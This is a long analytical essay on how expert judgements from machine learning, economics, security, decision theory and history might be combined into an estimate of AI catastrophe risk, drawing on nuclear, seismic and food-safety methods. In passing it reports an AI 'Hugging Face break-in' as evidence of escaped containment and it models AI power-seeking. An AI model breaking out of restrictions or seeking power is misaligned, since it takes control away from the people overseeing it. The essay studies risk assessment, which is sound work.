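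A judge who accepts any argument without an identifiable error will accept false arguments whose errors are hard to find, but one who distrusts all long arguments will reject many good ones. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose an alternative in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates the probability of each part instead of having to find the false one. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts would not overturn the conclusion.

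Many arguments about AI catastrophe are sensitive to small changes in how likely each premise is. If an argument depends on five independent claims, lowering the probability of each from 0.9 to 0.8 nearly halves the probability that all five are true, and few experts could say which figure describes their own confidence. A sceptic may fairly suspect that a long case for catastrophe contains an unnoticed error. The same suspicion applies at least as strongly to a company's long case that its system is safe, because the company has to rule out every way the system could fail and has a financial reason to want the argument to succeed.

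### Testing the result

Aircraft designers combine aerodynamics, metallurgy, chemistry and computer science, and probably nobody understands every step behind a modern airliner. Nguyen uses this example to answer Millgram's claim that outsiders cannot tell which experts to trust. Laypeople can trust aeronautical engineers, he writes, because "planes do not generally fall out of the sky". He calls this a litmus test, a sign of success that a non-expert can recognise. Trust can then pass from one field to another, so that someone who trusts engineers because their machines work has a reason to trust the mathematicians and physicists whose results the engineers rely on.

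Nguyen thinks specialists can also limit missed defeaters by sharing less. For example, a laboratory that has invented a complicated blood test could tell doctors exactly how to collect the sample, do the analysis itself and send back one number with a list of warnings, instead of publishing every detail for other researchers to attempt. Mistakes can then arise only where the sample goes in and the number comes out. Programmers connect software written by different teams similarly.

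Some results about AI are easy to test. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check the attack on HAWK in a few hours by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. The improvement on AES is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it line by line, but a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

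Researchers can also test whether AI research is speeding itself up, at least in its early stages. Jaffe and Sherburn can repeat their measurements with each new model. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates imply different rates of progress for a company that adds many AI researchers without adding chips. If the company's progress barely changes, that would support the pessimistic estimate.

Researchers can't test the full argument for AI catastrophe the way designers test an aircraft. They can test the links between its steps only on weaker systems and smaller failures, and then have to judge whether the results will hold for stronger systems and larger failures.

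## Methods and institutions that join the parts

Engineers who plan for nuclear accidents and earthquakes also have to combine findings from many fields about events too rare to test directly. They have found ways to make someone responsible for the questions that connect those fields, and several groups have tried something similar for AI.

### Nuclear emergencies

After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, European governments responded in different, often conflicting ways, which confused the public. Research institutes in several countries then built RODOS, a shared computer system to help officials decide what to do after a radioactive release. *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) describes how RODOS worked.

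RODOS was a chain of modules, each built by different scientists. One module estimated how likely the nuclear plant was to release contamination, others estimated how far it would spread, and others estimated how it would affect people, animals and plants. Officials could then compare strategies. In one sample output, relocating 706,000 people would prevent about 3,200 fatal cancers and cost 28 billion roubles. Relocating 3,000 and protecting the rest in other ways would prevent about 380 and cost half as much.

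Some modules produced probabilities and many produced single figures, and nobody had worked out how to combine them. Each module therefore passed only a list of averages to the next, without the uncertainty. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith, 2017) warns that leaving out the uncertainty can lead officials to choose the wrong policy.

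Suppose a radioactive cloud is equally likely to hit a town, giving people a dose of 20 units, or to miss it. The average dose is 10. If evacuation is worthwhile only above 15 units, a health module that uses only the average will produce advice to stay, despite an even chance that people should leave. Forecasts of AI can lose information in the same way. An economist who hears only that machine learning researchers expect machines to do every task by 2047 won't know that the same researchers gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2027.

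### Conditions for combining panels

Smith and colleagues identified conditions under which panels of experts can work separately and still produce a coherent overall judgement, as if one person had seen all the evidence. In effect, these are the conditions under which it is legitimate to defer to each panel on its own part of a question.

The panels must first agree on which policies they are comparing, what counts as a good outcome, and what affects what. Leonelli and colleagues add that the panels must agree on who is expert in what, and adopt each expert panel's beliefs as their own.

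Agreement on how the panels' answers will fit together has to come early because it determines what each panel should report. For example, one panel might judge how likely food is to become contaminated, while another judges the quality controls that should catch it. If the second panel estimates how likely the controls are to fail when food is contaminated, anyone can calculate how likely contaminated food is to reach the public. If it gives only an overall failure rate, the calculation requires a further assumption. Smith and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to combine experts' answers if nobody has planned the structure beforehand. Anyone who collects existing surveys about AI faces this problem, because the surveys were not planned to fit together.

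The panels' evidence must also be separate. Another example from the same paper can be put in terms of 100 batches of food:

| | Controls failed | Controls worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Safe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The contamination panel sees only that half the batches were contaminated, and the controls panel sees only that the controls failed for half. If they multiply their figures, they conclude that 25 per cent of batches are dangerous, whereas someone who saw the whole table would say about 5 per cent.

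Seeing only the final outcome causes a different problem. If the panels learn just that five batches in 100 poisoned somebody, they cannot tell whether contamination is rare or the controls are good, so anything one panel later discovers about contamination bears on the other panel's judgement of the controls. The record on AI is similar. No AI catastrophe has happened, but nobody knows how far this is because the systems are weak, their aims are harmless or the barriers are strong. If machine learning researchers found that existing systems were much more capable than anyone had thought, security researchers would have reason to think better of how the barriers had performed so far, but panels working alone would miss this connection.

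| Condition | What it requires | The difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed structure | Everyone accepts the same variables and the same links between them | There is no agreed list of premises |
| Separate responsibilities | One panel answers for each variable, and the others adopt its judgement | Researchers disagree about who is expert on containment |
| Separately informed panels | What a panel learns about its own subject does not bear on another panel's | The Hugging Face break-in was evidence about both capability and containment |
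| Separate starting points | What everyone already knows does not link the panels' uncertainties | If AI proves unexpectedly good at finding flaws, several panels are wrong at once |

These conditions allow the events themselves to depend on one another. For instance, containment can depend on capability, provided security researchers give a separate answer for each capability level.

Smith and colleagues recommend rules about which evidence the panels may use in the formal calculation. Evidence that is ambiguous or bears on several panels' subjects can stay out of the calculation and serve as a check. This works for food, where there is plenty of other data, but for AI it would exclude incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which are among the most informative evidence available.

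Flooding can disrupt both growing food and distributing it, so expert panels on each may contradict each other if they make their own flood forecasts. In *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, Barons, Fonseca and colleagues (2020) suggest that both panels use the forecast of a panel on flood risk. For AI, the equivalent would be a single capability forecast, with its full range of uncertainty, that economists, security researchers and historians all used. When experts disagree about whether one thing affects another, Barons and colleagues start by assuming that it does, unless the experts agree that the effect is weak. Multiplying the five fields' probabilities instead assumes that the things they describe don't affect one another.

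No panel can supply the structure alone. In the nuclear and food projects, the structure came from meetings of experts, officials and others with a stake in the decision. Leonelli and colleagues say that the people responsible for the decision must work together and try to act as a single unit. This would be hard for rival AI companies, their critics and competing governments.

The structure can also be wrong even when each panel's model works well. Smith and colleagues call this a challenging issue and propose comparing a policy's predicted effects with what happens after a government adopts it. A council can do this with free school meals, but for AI catastrophe, people can compare predictions with outcomes only for the early steps towards it. The structure may therefore go untested for the later steps, which matter most.

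### Earthquakes and the integrator

To estimate how strongly the ground might shake at a nuclear plant, geologists must judge where and how often earthquakes start, and other specialists must judge how the shaking travels to the site. In the 1980s, two major studies of nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two partners then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better way of using experts. Several countries now use the process described in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018).

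The people who join the parts are called technical integrators, and they are responsible for the result. They first collect the available data and models, and in larger studies they hold workshops where supporters defend rival models. They then build their own model, which should capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations", meaning a best estimate, the shape of the uncertainty around it, and the upper and lower limits. A separate panel reviews the work throughout, and the study is complete only when the panel has written a closing letter.

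Integrators can reject a model they consider indefensible, and the guidelines tell them not to give it a small weight just to include everyone. They can also build a model that no expert proposed. They must justify each choice in writing, in enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the calculation. SSHAC thus gives someone the job of connecting the questions, which none of the five fields does for AI.

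The process also has safeguards against common errors of judgement. Team leaders ask experts for every assumption behind an assessment, which is a practical way to find scope conditions. They also try to stop integrators from steering towards an answer they expect. The NRC suggests showing early results only in relative form, so that the team can see which inputs matter without seeing how dangerous the site looks. Similarly, people estimating the parts of the AI question could finish their work before seeing the total.

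SSHAC provides weaker feedback. The NRC says that there is no quantitative test of whether the integrators have captured the right range, and that nobody would need the process if there were one. The process offers assurance that they considered the evidence properly, not that they are right. But seismologists do get feedback on parts of the estimate because small earthquakes are common, and the NRC lists ground-motion recordings that contradict all current models as a possible reason to reopen a study. AI companies and governments may also change their behaviour in response to a risk estimate, whereas earthquakes don't respond to hazard estimates.

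### Merging causal models

Computer scientists have studied the related problem of how a policymaker can combine several experts' diagrams of what causes what. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, show that this is possible if the experts agree about how the variables they share affect one another, even if some describe the steps in more detail. The combined diagram keeps every conclusion that followed from any one expert's diagram. If the diagrams conflict only in part, the policymaker can sometimes isolate that part and combine the rest.

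Experts sometimes disagree only because they have studied different things. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of two scientists studying a chemical reaction. One knows how temperature affects the reaction but hasn't considered how temperature affects the supply of an ingredient, and the reverse is true of the other. Their causal diagrams conflict, but each scientist can explain what the other observed, so a combined diagram can take each part from the scientist who studied it more thoroughly.

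An economist who never considered security testing and a security researcher who found that it delays adoption could combine their models by merging their diagrams. But if both had studied testing and only one had found a delay, merging the diagrams would not settle which of them was right.

### Open Philanthropy's reports

Karnofsky's 2021 forecast of transformative AI relied on reports, many of them by Open Philanthropy, that covered different parts of the question. Most of the reports were sent to reviewers from the relevant discipline.

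| Report | Reviewers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Bio Anchors*, on when people could afford to train a model as large as a human brain | Machine learning researchers | About an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
| *Brain Computation*, used in *Bio Anchors* | Neuroscientists | An estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain |
| *Semi-informative Priors*, on what past years, money and researchers alone suggest | Academics who study uncertainty or probability | 20% by 2100 |
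| *Explosive Growth*, on whether economics rules out a great acceleration | Economists | No good economic reason to dismiss transformative AI this century |
| *Human Trajectory*, on the long history of economic growth | None of its own, though *Explosive Growth* used much of its analysis | Explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, if past trends continue |
| *Past AI Forecasts*, on earlier hype | None | People often exaggerate how much hype there was |

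The two reports without their own reviews are both about history. Karnofsky acknowledges that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but says that none of their objections seemed to show that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus.

His estimate for 2100 was about two-thirds, between the 20 per cent and 80 per cent in the table. He gave no formula for reaching it, and his account of the reviews includes none of that final step. An economist could have approved *Explosive Growth*, and a neuroscientist could have approved *Brain Computation*, without either endorsing the two-thirds estimate. The reports also covered only whether and when transformative AI would arrive, so they bear mainly on the capability claim and partly on use.

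### Epoch AI's model

*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, connects machine learning to economics in an integrated assessment model, like those that economists such as Nordhaus built for climate change. In the model, investment pays for more chips and better software, which allow AI to do more tasks. The economy then grows, which leads to more investment in AI.

The link between the two fields is an equation for the share of tasks that AI can do. In simplified form it is

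share of tasks = *f* + (1 − *f*) × (log *C* − log *S*) / (log *T* − log *S*)

Here *C* is the computing power used to train the largest system, adjusted for better software. *S* is the level at which the share of tasks AI can do starts to rise from its initial value *f*, and *T* is the level at which AI can do all tasks. Suppose *f* is 10 per cent and *T* is 100 million times *S*, or eight tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase in computing power then adds about 11 percentage points to the share. If *T* is only 10,000 times *S*, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 points and automation is more sudden.

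Users can choose these numbers and see how growth changes. This is a clear improvement on Korinek and Suh's use of a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, because anyone can see the machine learning assumption and how much depends on it. The equation makes the connecting question precise, but users still have to guess the answer. Epoch AI says that the computing power needed for automation is highly uncertain and that there is very little evidence for many of the key numbers.

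Epoch AI assumes that enough computing power eventually leads to full automation, and users of its model can't change this assumption. An optional part of the model lets investors doubt it, but their doubts always turn out to be wrong. Users can't simulate a world where AI stops permanently at 80 per cent of tasks, however much computing power it gets. Economists who believe in weak links care about this case most.

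The model also leaves out possible shortages of training data, which could make automation arrive later than *GATE* predicts. It omits AI's effect on research outside AI too, which could make its growth predictions too low. It assumes that a benevolent planner runs the whole economy for consumers' benefit, so companies cannot race one another and AI has no aims of its own. It covers only two of the five parts of the argument, capability and use, and leaves out power-seeking, containment and the adjustment of institutions.

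### The official reports

*International AI Safety Report 2026* covers more of the argument, including what AI can do, the risks it may create and how people might manage them. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: capabilities, harmful propensities and an enabling environment. These could serve as a first draft of the structure that Smith and colleagues say panels need. Because governments that disagree about much else helped choose the report's advisers, the draft might also be more widely accepted than one person's list of premises.

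A structure can't produce a probability without numbers, and the report doesn't estimate how likely severe loss of control is. Its contributors summarise the research on each condition and point out where experts disagree, but no one is responsible for judging what those findings imply together, as a SSHAC integrator would be.

The UN's scientific panel also gives no estimate. Its caution is understandable given how little evidence there is, and a precise figure might have been worse than none, but leaving out an estimate makes mistakes harder to find. Climate scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change use terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent, so others can later check how often such claims came true. Readers can't check a warning about AI that way if it doesn't include a probability.

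Both groups depend on evidence that companies choose to share. Anyone writing from published research alone would have missed the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

### Specialists and forecasters together

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked participants for probabilities. They were 80 specialists in AI and other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and later joined teams that mixed the two groups. The tournament lasted months, and participants could win money for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

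The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. They gave chances of 12 and about 2 per cent, respectively, that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Neither question covers every AI catastrophe, because people could permanently lose power without dying.

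In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Over eight weeks they read each other's arguments and talked at length. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave about a 40 per cent chance of some very bad outcome from AI in that time, and the sceptics gave about 30 per cent. The sceptics mainly expected dangerous developments to take far longer.

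Since 2025 the institute has also run a regular panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people who work in industry and policy. The early results showed no systematic differences between these professions, which is surprising because the disciplines were far apart in Nordhaus's survey on climate damage. The reason may be that much of the panel's work concerns AI progress over the next few years, and economists may simply follow machine learning researchers on that subject. Economists and AI specialists did differ when Karger and colleagues asked them how fast the economy would grow if AI progress was rapid.

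In all of these exercises, everyone answers every part of the question, rather than each part going to the people who know most about it, so a computer scientist's guess about regulation can count as much as a lawyer's. Discussion in mixed teams should help, because participants can ask a specialist before answering. But each forecast is still one person's opinion about the whole question, and the median of these opinions has no structure that anyone could check or correct.

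### Who would find out about a mistake

| Attempt | Who answers for the overall conclusion | What could reveal a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's reports | Karnofsky | The date transformative AI arrives, and trends in the cost of training |
| *GATE* | The user who picks the numbers | Spending, automation and growth over the next few years |
| The international report and the UN panel | Nobody, since neither gives a probability | New evidence, though mostly about particular claims |
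| The forecasting tournament and panels | Nobody, since the result is a median | Hundreds of short-run questions with known answers |

The forecasting panels provide the best feedback. Participants learn within months or years whether they were right, and the institute publishes their failures. But this feedback concerns progress in AI much more than catastrophe. Short-run accuracy hardly correlated with views on long-term risk, so a good record of predicting next year's benchmark results is weak evidence that someone's forecasts for the end of the century are right.

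Epoch AI's model has no wages or interest rates because a planner makes all the decisions. Adding prices would let economists check its predictions sooner, since investors who expected explosive growth would probably demand higher interest rates years before it began. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to build a version with prices.

Even then, people would mostly check whether AI had become capable and whether firms were using it. They would get feedback on the links to power-seeking and containment mainly from incidents and controlled tests.

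### Integrators who share assumptions

People who volunteer to join the parts are seldom a random sample of experts. Most of them already thought AI might transform the world, which is why they took up the work. They also rely on one another. Epoch AI based the automation equation in *GATE* partly on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky calls *Bio Anchors*. If that report is wrong about how computing power leads to capability, *GATE* is probably wrong too, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Open Philanthropy has also funded both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Bengio leads the international report and co-chairs the UN panel.

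Outside reviewers can't easily correct for this, because each tends to see only one part. An economist can check the mathematics of growth, and a machine learning researcher can check the cost of training, but both can miss a mistaken assumption about how the two connect.

Karnofsky replies to the charge of insularity partly by arguing that critics need something definite to criticize. He and his colleagues first took their ideas to AI researchers and economists, but could not state the arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute them, so they wrote the reports.

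Some evidence supports his side. Open Philanthropy paid for forecasting projects in which superforecasters put the danger far below what its own staff believed, and the institute published the results, so sharing a funder evidently doesn't guarantee agreement. The assumptions in *GATE* are also easy to criticise because Epoch AI wrote them down, whereas the assumptions behind most opinions about AI, including sceptical ones, are unstated.

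His reply is a good reason to take these integrators' work seriously, but not to adopt their conclusions unchecked. To do that, outsiders would need some assurance that people with different assumptions had a real chance to change the result. The SSHAC process tries to provide this by inviting the researchers who developed controversial models, recording conflicts of interest and having reviewers follow the work from the start. Nobody seems to have run such a study on AI catastrophe. It would also need a substitute for small earthquakes. AI companies could supply part of this by reporting every case in which a system got past a restriction, along with the number of tests in which none did.

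## How much independent judgement is left

Until somebody runs such a study, people who want an overall view of AI catastrophe have to combine the fields' answers themselves or do without one. Some writers would limit them to concepts that established fields have already tested, while others would let them ignore a field on any question it had no incentive to get right. People could also defer to each field on its own part of the question and judge only how the parts connect, or decline to give a probability.

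### Using only tested concepts

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs about whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson distrusted the concepts Yudkowsky was using. In *Test Near, Apply Far* (2008), he wrote that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should try them on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. For example, someone who proposes a new kind of matter to explain voids in the distant universe should first ask where to find or make some nearby.

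A person who followed this rule would rely on economists' growth models, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking against data and one another. They would distrust ideas developed mainly to think about advanced AI, such as instrumental convergence. Hanson still holds this view. In a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, he calls the use of untested concepts his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

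Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have let anyone predict the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some imaginary observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. Yudkowsky also replied that the same data can support several concepts equally well. Computer chips had been doubling in speed about every 18 months, which fits both the idea that chips improve with calendar time and the idea that they improve with the time researchers spend thinking. Nobody could tell which was right, because every chip researcher so far had thought at human speed.

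Now suppose that the researchers were themselves software running on the latest chips, a scenario Yudkowsky called completely unrealistic but useful as an illustration. If progress depends on calendar time, each doubling still takes 18 months. If it depends on thinking time, each doubling halves the wait for the next, and the total never exceeds three years:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

Physical limits would take effect long before then. But both concepts had passed the same tests on nearby cases, and they lead to very different conclusions about the distant one.

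Hanson pointed to his own growth model as a better approach. Yudkowsky objected that it made workers cheaper but left out minds that think faster than people, and asked how many new assumptions one can add to a standard model before it no longer counts as tested. Hanson answered that economists' simplest models use a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers with their hours, speed and training. He accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently, but gave no general test for when a model has changed too much.

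A commenter on *Vet Abstractions* pointed out that respected communities ran medicine before the twentieth century and physics before the seventeenth, and they were wrong about most things. A concept therefore needs to have survived experiments or proofs, not just to have been accepted in a field for a long time. By this standard, Hanson's rule counts less against ideas about AI than it did in 2008, because researchers can now test some of them. The Hugging Face break-in gave instrumental convergence some support. The rule is a good reason to be less confident in untested ideas, but anyone who drops a claim because its concepts are new is in effect treating it as false, which also requires evidence.

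### Fields with no reason to get it right

Yudkowsky later defended a much freer rule in *Inadequate Equilibria*. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), proposes applying the economic idea of efficient markets to other institutions to predict where society will already be doing about as well as it can. He imagines a research system in which academics take any project that brings enough citations and funders back any project that brings enough prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither will go undone, even if everybody can see its value. A public-spirited researcher or funder cannot fix this alone, because each needs the other.

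The questions about AI that connect different disciplines seem to be neglected. An economist can build a career on growth models and a security researcher on breaking defences, but neither has had much to gain from working out how one subject affects the other. So if economists say little about containment, or spend only a few seconds on a survey question about extinction, a person could disregard that and still accept what they say about growth.

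Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, thinks that contrarians are most plausible where bad incentives stop an institution from adopting a sensible policy, even though many of its own experts may know better. Yudkowsky's example was the Bank of Japan. He had concluded from economics blogs that it was printing too little money, and he wrote that Japan's economy had been shrinking but grew by 2.3 per cent once the bank changed course in 2013. Aaronson accepted the example. But Matthew Barnett checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) and found that output had not been falling, except during the global recession, and that its trend hardly changed. He concluded that one of the book's two main examples of an outsider knowing better did not show what Yudkowsky said it did, though he did not think the bank had been wrong to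 print more money.

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* raises a more general objection with the question "How are you better?" Amateur economists may have the same political biases as professionals, and know less. Experts may be more reliable even when only they are biased. Drug companies want favourable results, for example, but favourable results are easier to get for a drug that works. Lewis compares the best contrarians he knows of to venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance but still wrong most of the time.

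Lewis's objection is strong against someone who rejects a field's finding on its own subject. It is weaker on questions that connect fields, because there is often no expert finding for the amateur to improve on. Lewis distinguishes cases where experts have made a surprising error from cases where expertise is surprisingly absent, and these questions mostly belong to the second group. Poor incentives can explain why nobody has answered a question well, but they give an outsider no reason to feel confident about answering it.

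### Deferring on the parts and managing the connections

A more cautious person could accept each field's verdict on its own claim, judge how the claims affect one another, and allow a wide margin of error in those judgements. If the experts all reject a conclusion that their verdicts imply, this person would try to find out why.

Nguyen describes several kinds of intellectual autonomy that such a person has to trade off against one another. Direct autonomy means understanding the evidence and arguments for oneself. Delegational autonomy means choosing, for good reasons, to trust people whose work one cannot follow, while still taking responsibility for the whole. For example, Nguyen, who knew the philosophy of games, once wrote a paper with an expert who knew the game design literature. Neither had time to read everything the other had read, but both signed the result. Management autonomy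 means controlling how delegated pieces of work fit together without examining the pieces themselves.

Nguyen argues that people have to choose between knowing the details of a small system and understanding the overall structure of a large one. Studying a field's internal arguments can even do harm, because someone who half understands an argument gets "the illusion of control". Someone who reads two papers on computer security and then adjusts the security researchers' estimate will probably make it worse. They would do better to leave the estimate alone and ask what kind of attacker the researchers assumed.

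Keeping track of how claims connect also makes beliefs easier to revise. Nguyen cites the philosopher Philip Nickel, who points out that a person who has only memorised a conclusion cannot adapt it when conditions change. If news came that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography, someone who had memorised "5 per cent" from a survey would not know what to do with it, but someone who had kept track of the connections would know to reconsider containment.

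The main objection is that connecting fields takes a skill that outsiders lack. Levy and Varley understand deference fairly loosely, as taking experts' opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously and dissenting cautiously. But the sense of how and to whom to defer, which they call a sense of the "guardrails", is largely know-how gained through long experience in a field, and outsiders almost never have it. Someone connecting five fields would need it in each one. Levy has also argued that novices who rely heavily on criteria for choosing experts are doing something close to trespassing, and at least as unreliable.

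Specialists have this problem too. Security researchers and economists have long experience of their own fields, but hardly anyone has long experience of how the two fields interact when AI systems are highly capable. That is a good reason for wide margins and for showing each proposed connection to people in both fields, who may spot a missing scope condition at once. It is not a good reason to leave the judgement to a specialist from either field.

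### Giving no probability

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI. They do not object to forecasting as research. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they think nobody can justify any particular probability of human extinction from AI.

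An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but forecasters of AI risk have no record of similar events. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small ones and use physics to work out how large a catastrophic one would be. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

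Track records can't show which forecasters are right about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 per cent. Telling them apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Forecasters can therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers without hurting their records.

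This argument is weaker when the disputed probabilities are larger. The same rough formula divides 1 by the fourth power of the lowest probability the forecaster will give, so it would take about 10,000 forecasts to expose someone who never went below 10 per cent. That is still a lot, and skill at other questions may not carry over to AI catastrophe. But a dispute between 1 and 30 per cent is less hopeless than one between 1 per cent and one in a million.

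Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high.

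*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probability estimates of AI risk, arguing that they let people see who predicts AI progress accurately and that governments can use them alongside scenario planning. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem with such estimates that supports the essay's case. If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk of extinction near zero, but people would still need to prepare. An estimate that already assumes a good response cannot show whether the response is necessary, and forecasters of AI catastrophe rarely say what response they assume.

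### One set of verdicts, four answers

Suppose machine learning researchers put the capability claim at 80 per cent, and economists put fast and wide use at 90 per cent if such systems exist, whatever else is true of them. The probability of both is then 72 per cent. Suppose also that the other three fields give no numbers. Decision theorists say that systems with certain goals would have reason to seek power, security researchers say that nobody should rely on barriers against a highly capable system, and historians say that institutions usually adjust late. The overall estimate then depends on the probabilities a person chooses for those three fields' claims.

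Someone using only tested concepts might think of an AI system as an employee who could betray an employer, and take all three numbers from experience with people. If 2 per cent would try to seize control, barriers would fail 30 per cent of the time, and institutions would then react too late 40 per cent of the time, the result is

0.72 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.002

Someone managing the connections might instead give each missing number a range: 5 to 60 per cent for power-seeking aims, 30 to 90 per cent for failed containment and 40 to 90 per cent for failure to adjust. Each range assumes that the earlier claims are true. The result is then between 0.4 and 35 per cent. If every value in each range is equally likely and the three vary independently, the average is about 9 per cent.

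| Rule | Where the missing numbers come from | Probability of all five claims |
|---|---|---|
| Use only tested concepts | Experience with people | 0.2% |
| Ignore fields with no incentive to get it right | The person's own judgement, without limits | Anything from 0 to 72% |
| Manage the connections | The person's own judgement, with wide margins | 0.4 to 35%, average 9% |
| Give no probability | Nowhere | None |

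The average is about 50 times the figure from tested concepts. Most of that gap comes from the number for power-seeking aims, which averages 32.5 per cent in the first case and is 2 per cent in the second. So the two people disagree mainly about whether experience with human employees applies to AI systems, which none of the five fields has settled.

A person who gives no probability of catastrophe still has to choose policies. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. A rule requiring companies to report containment failures costs 5 units, saves 8 by preventing ordinary break-ins, and cuts the risk of catastrophe by a twentieth. A long halt in AI development costs 500 units and cuts the risk by half.

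| Probability of catastrophe | Net benefit of reporting | Net benefit of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5 | −480 |
| 9% | 48 | −50 |
| 35% | 178 | 1,250 |

Reporting does some good in every row, so it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. But if the risk is 35 per cent, a government that does nothing more gives up a far larger benefit. On these figures, a halt is worth its cost when the risk is above 10 per cent, so anyone who rejects it as too costly is acting as if the risk were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they reject it as illegitimate, since a government should not restrict people because of a danger that reasonable people doubt. That is a serious argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but their further claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk needs evidence about the risk itself.

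### Who draws the web

The person who arrived at 9 per cent took two of the five probabilities from experts, supplied the other three, and chose which claims to include. Suppose someone adds a sixth necessary claim, that other AI systems still under human control fail to stop the first system, and gives it a probability of 30 per cent. The result falls from 9 per cent to 2.7 per cent. Suppose instead that someone keeps the original five claims and adds a separate route to catastrophe, in which people gradually hand over control, with a probability of 10 per cent. If the two routes are independent, the chance of catastrophe rises to about 18 per cent.

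These two people accept every verdict the fields have given, yet one thinks catastrophe is almost seven times as likely as the other does. By comparison, if machine learning researchers raised their figure for capability from 80 to 90 per cent, the original 9 per cent would become about 10. Lewis proposes deferring to experts on the weights but not on the web. This therefore leaves most of the result to the person drawing the web, at least while experts supply so few of the weights. That would change if a field firmly denied a claim that every route needs, but no field has done so.

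In a 2018 debate with Oliver Habryka, who worked on the design of online discussion platforms, Gregory Lewis warned that people can easily "gerrymander" the experts, adjusting who counts until they get the answer they wanted. He still thought that most people would do better by deferring to experts than by relying on their own judgement.

Habryka agreed that other people's opinions matter a great deal, but thought general reasoning skill often counts for more than knowledge of a subject. When planning a new building, he would trust a physicist who had helped to build only one over builders who had put up many by trial and error, because the physicist could explain why the first one stood. If he is right, the best people to draw the web may be skilled generalists. Lewis doubted that skill carries over so well, and pointed out that being very good at chess does not make someone very good at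 Go.

The 2022 tournament gives Habryka some support, since superforecasters did about as well overall as experts working in their own domains. But people could check the answers to those questions within a few years. Nobody has checked whether anyone, generalist or specialist, is good at drawing webs for events like an AI catastrophe.

Even the weights can require judgement as well as deference, because someone may have to turn an expert's vague answer into a number. Habryka had heard that when Open Philanthropy asked experts how likely various risks were, some answered "high" and could not say whether they meant 50 or 70 per cent.

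Lewis suggests that people keep two estimates, one based on their own reading of the evidence and one that also accounts for what everyone else thinks. He recommends publishing the first, because reporting figures already adjusted for other people's views distorts the average. Suppose three people's own estimates are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, which average about 0.53. If one of the people at 0.4 moves halfway towards 0.8 and reports 0.6, the average rises to 0.6, because the highest estimate now counts one and a half times.

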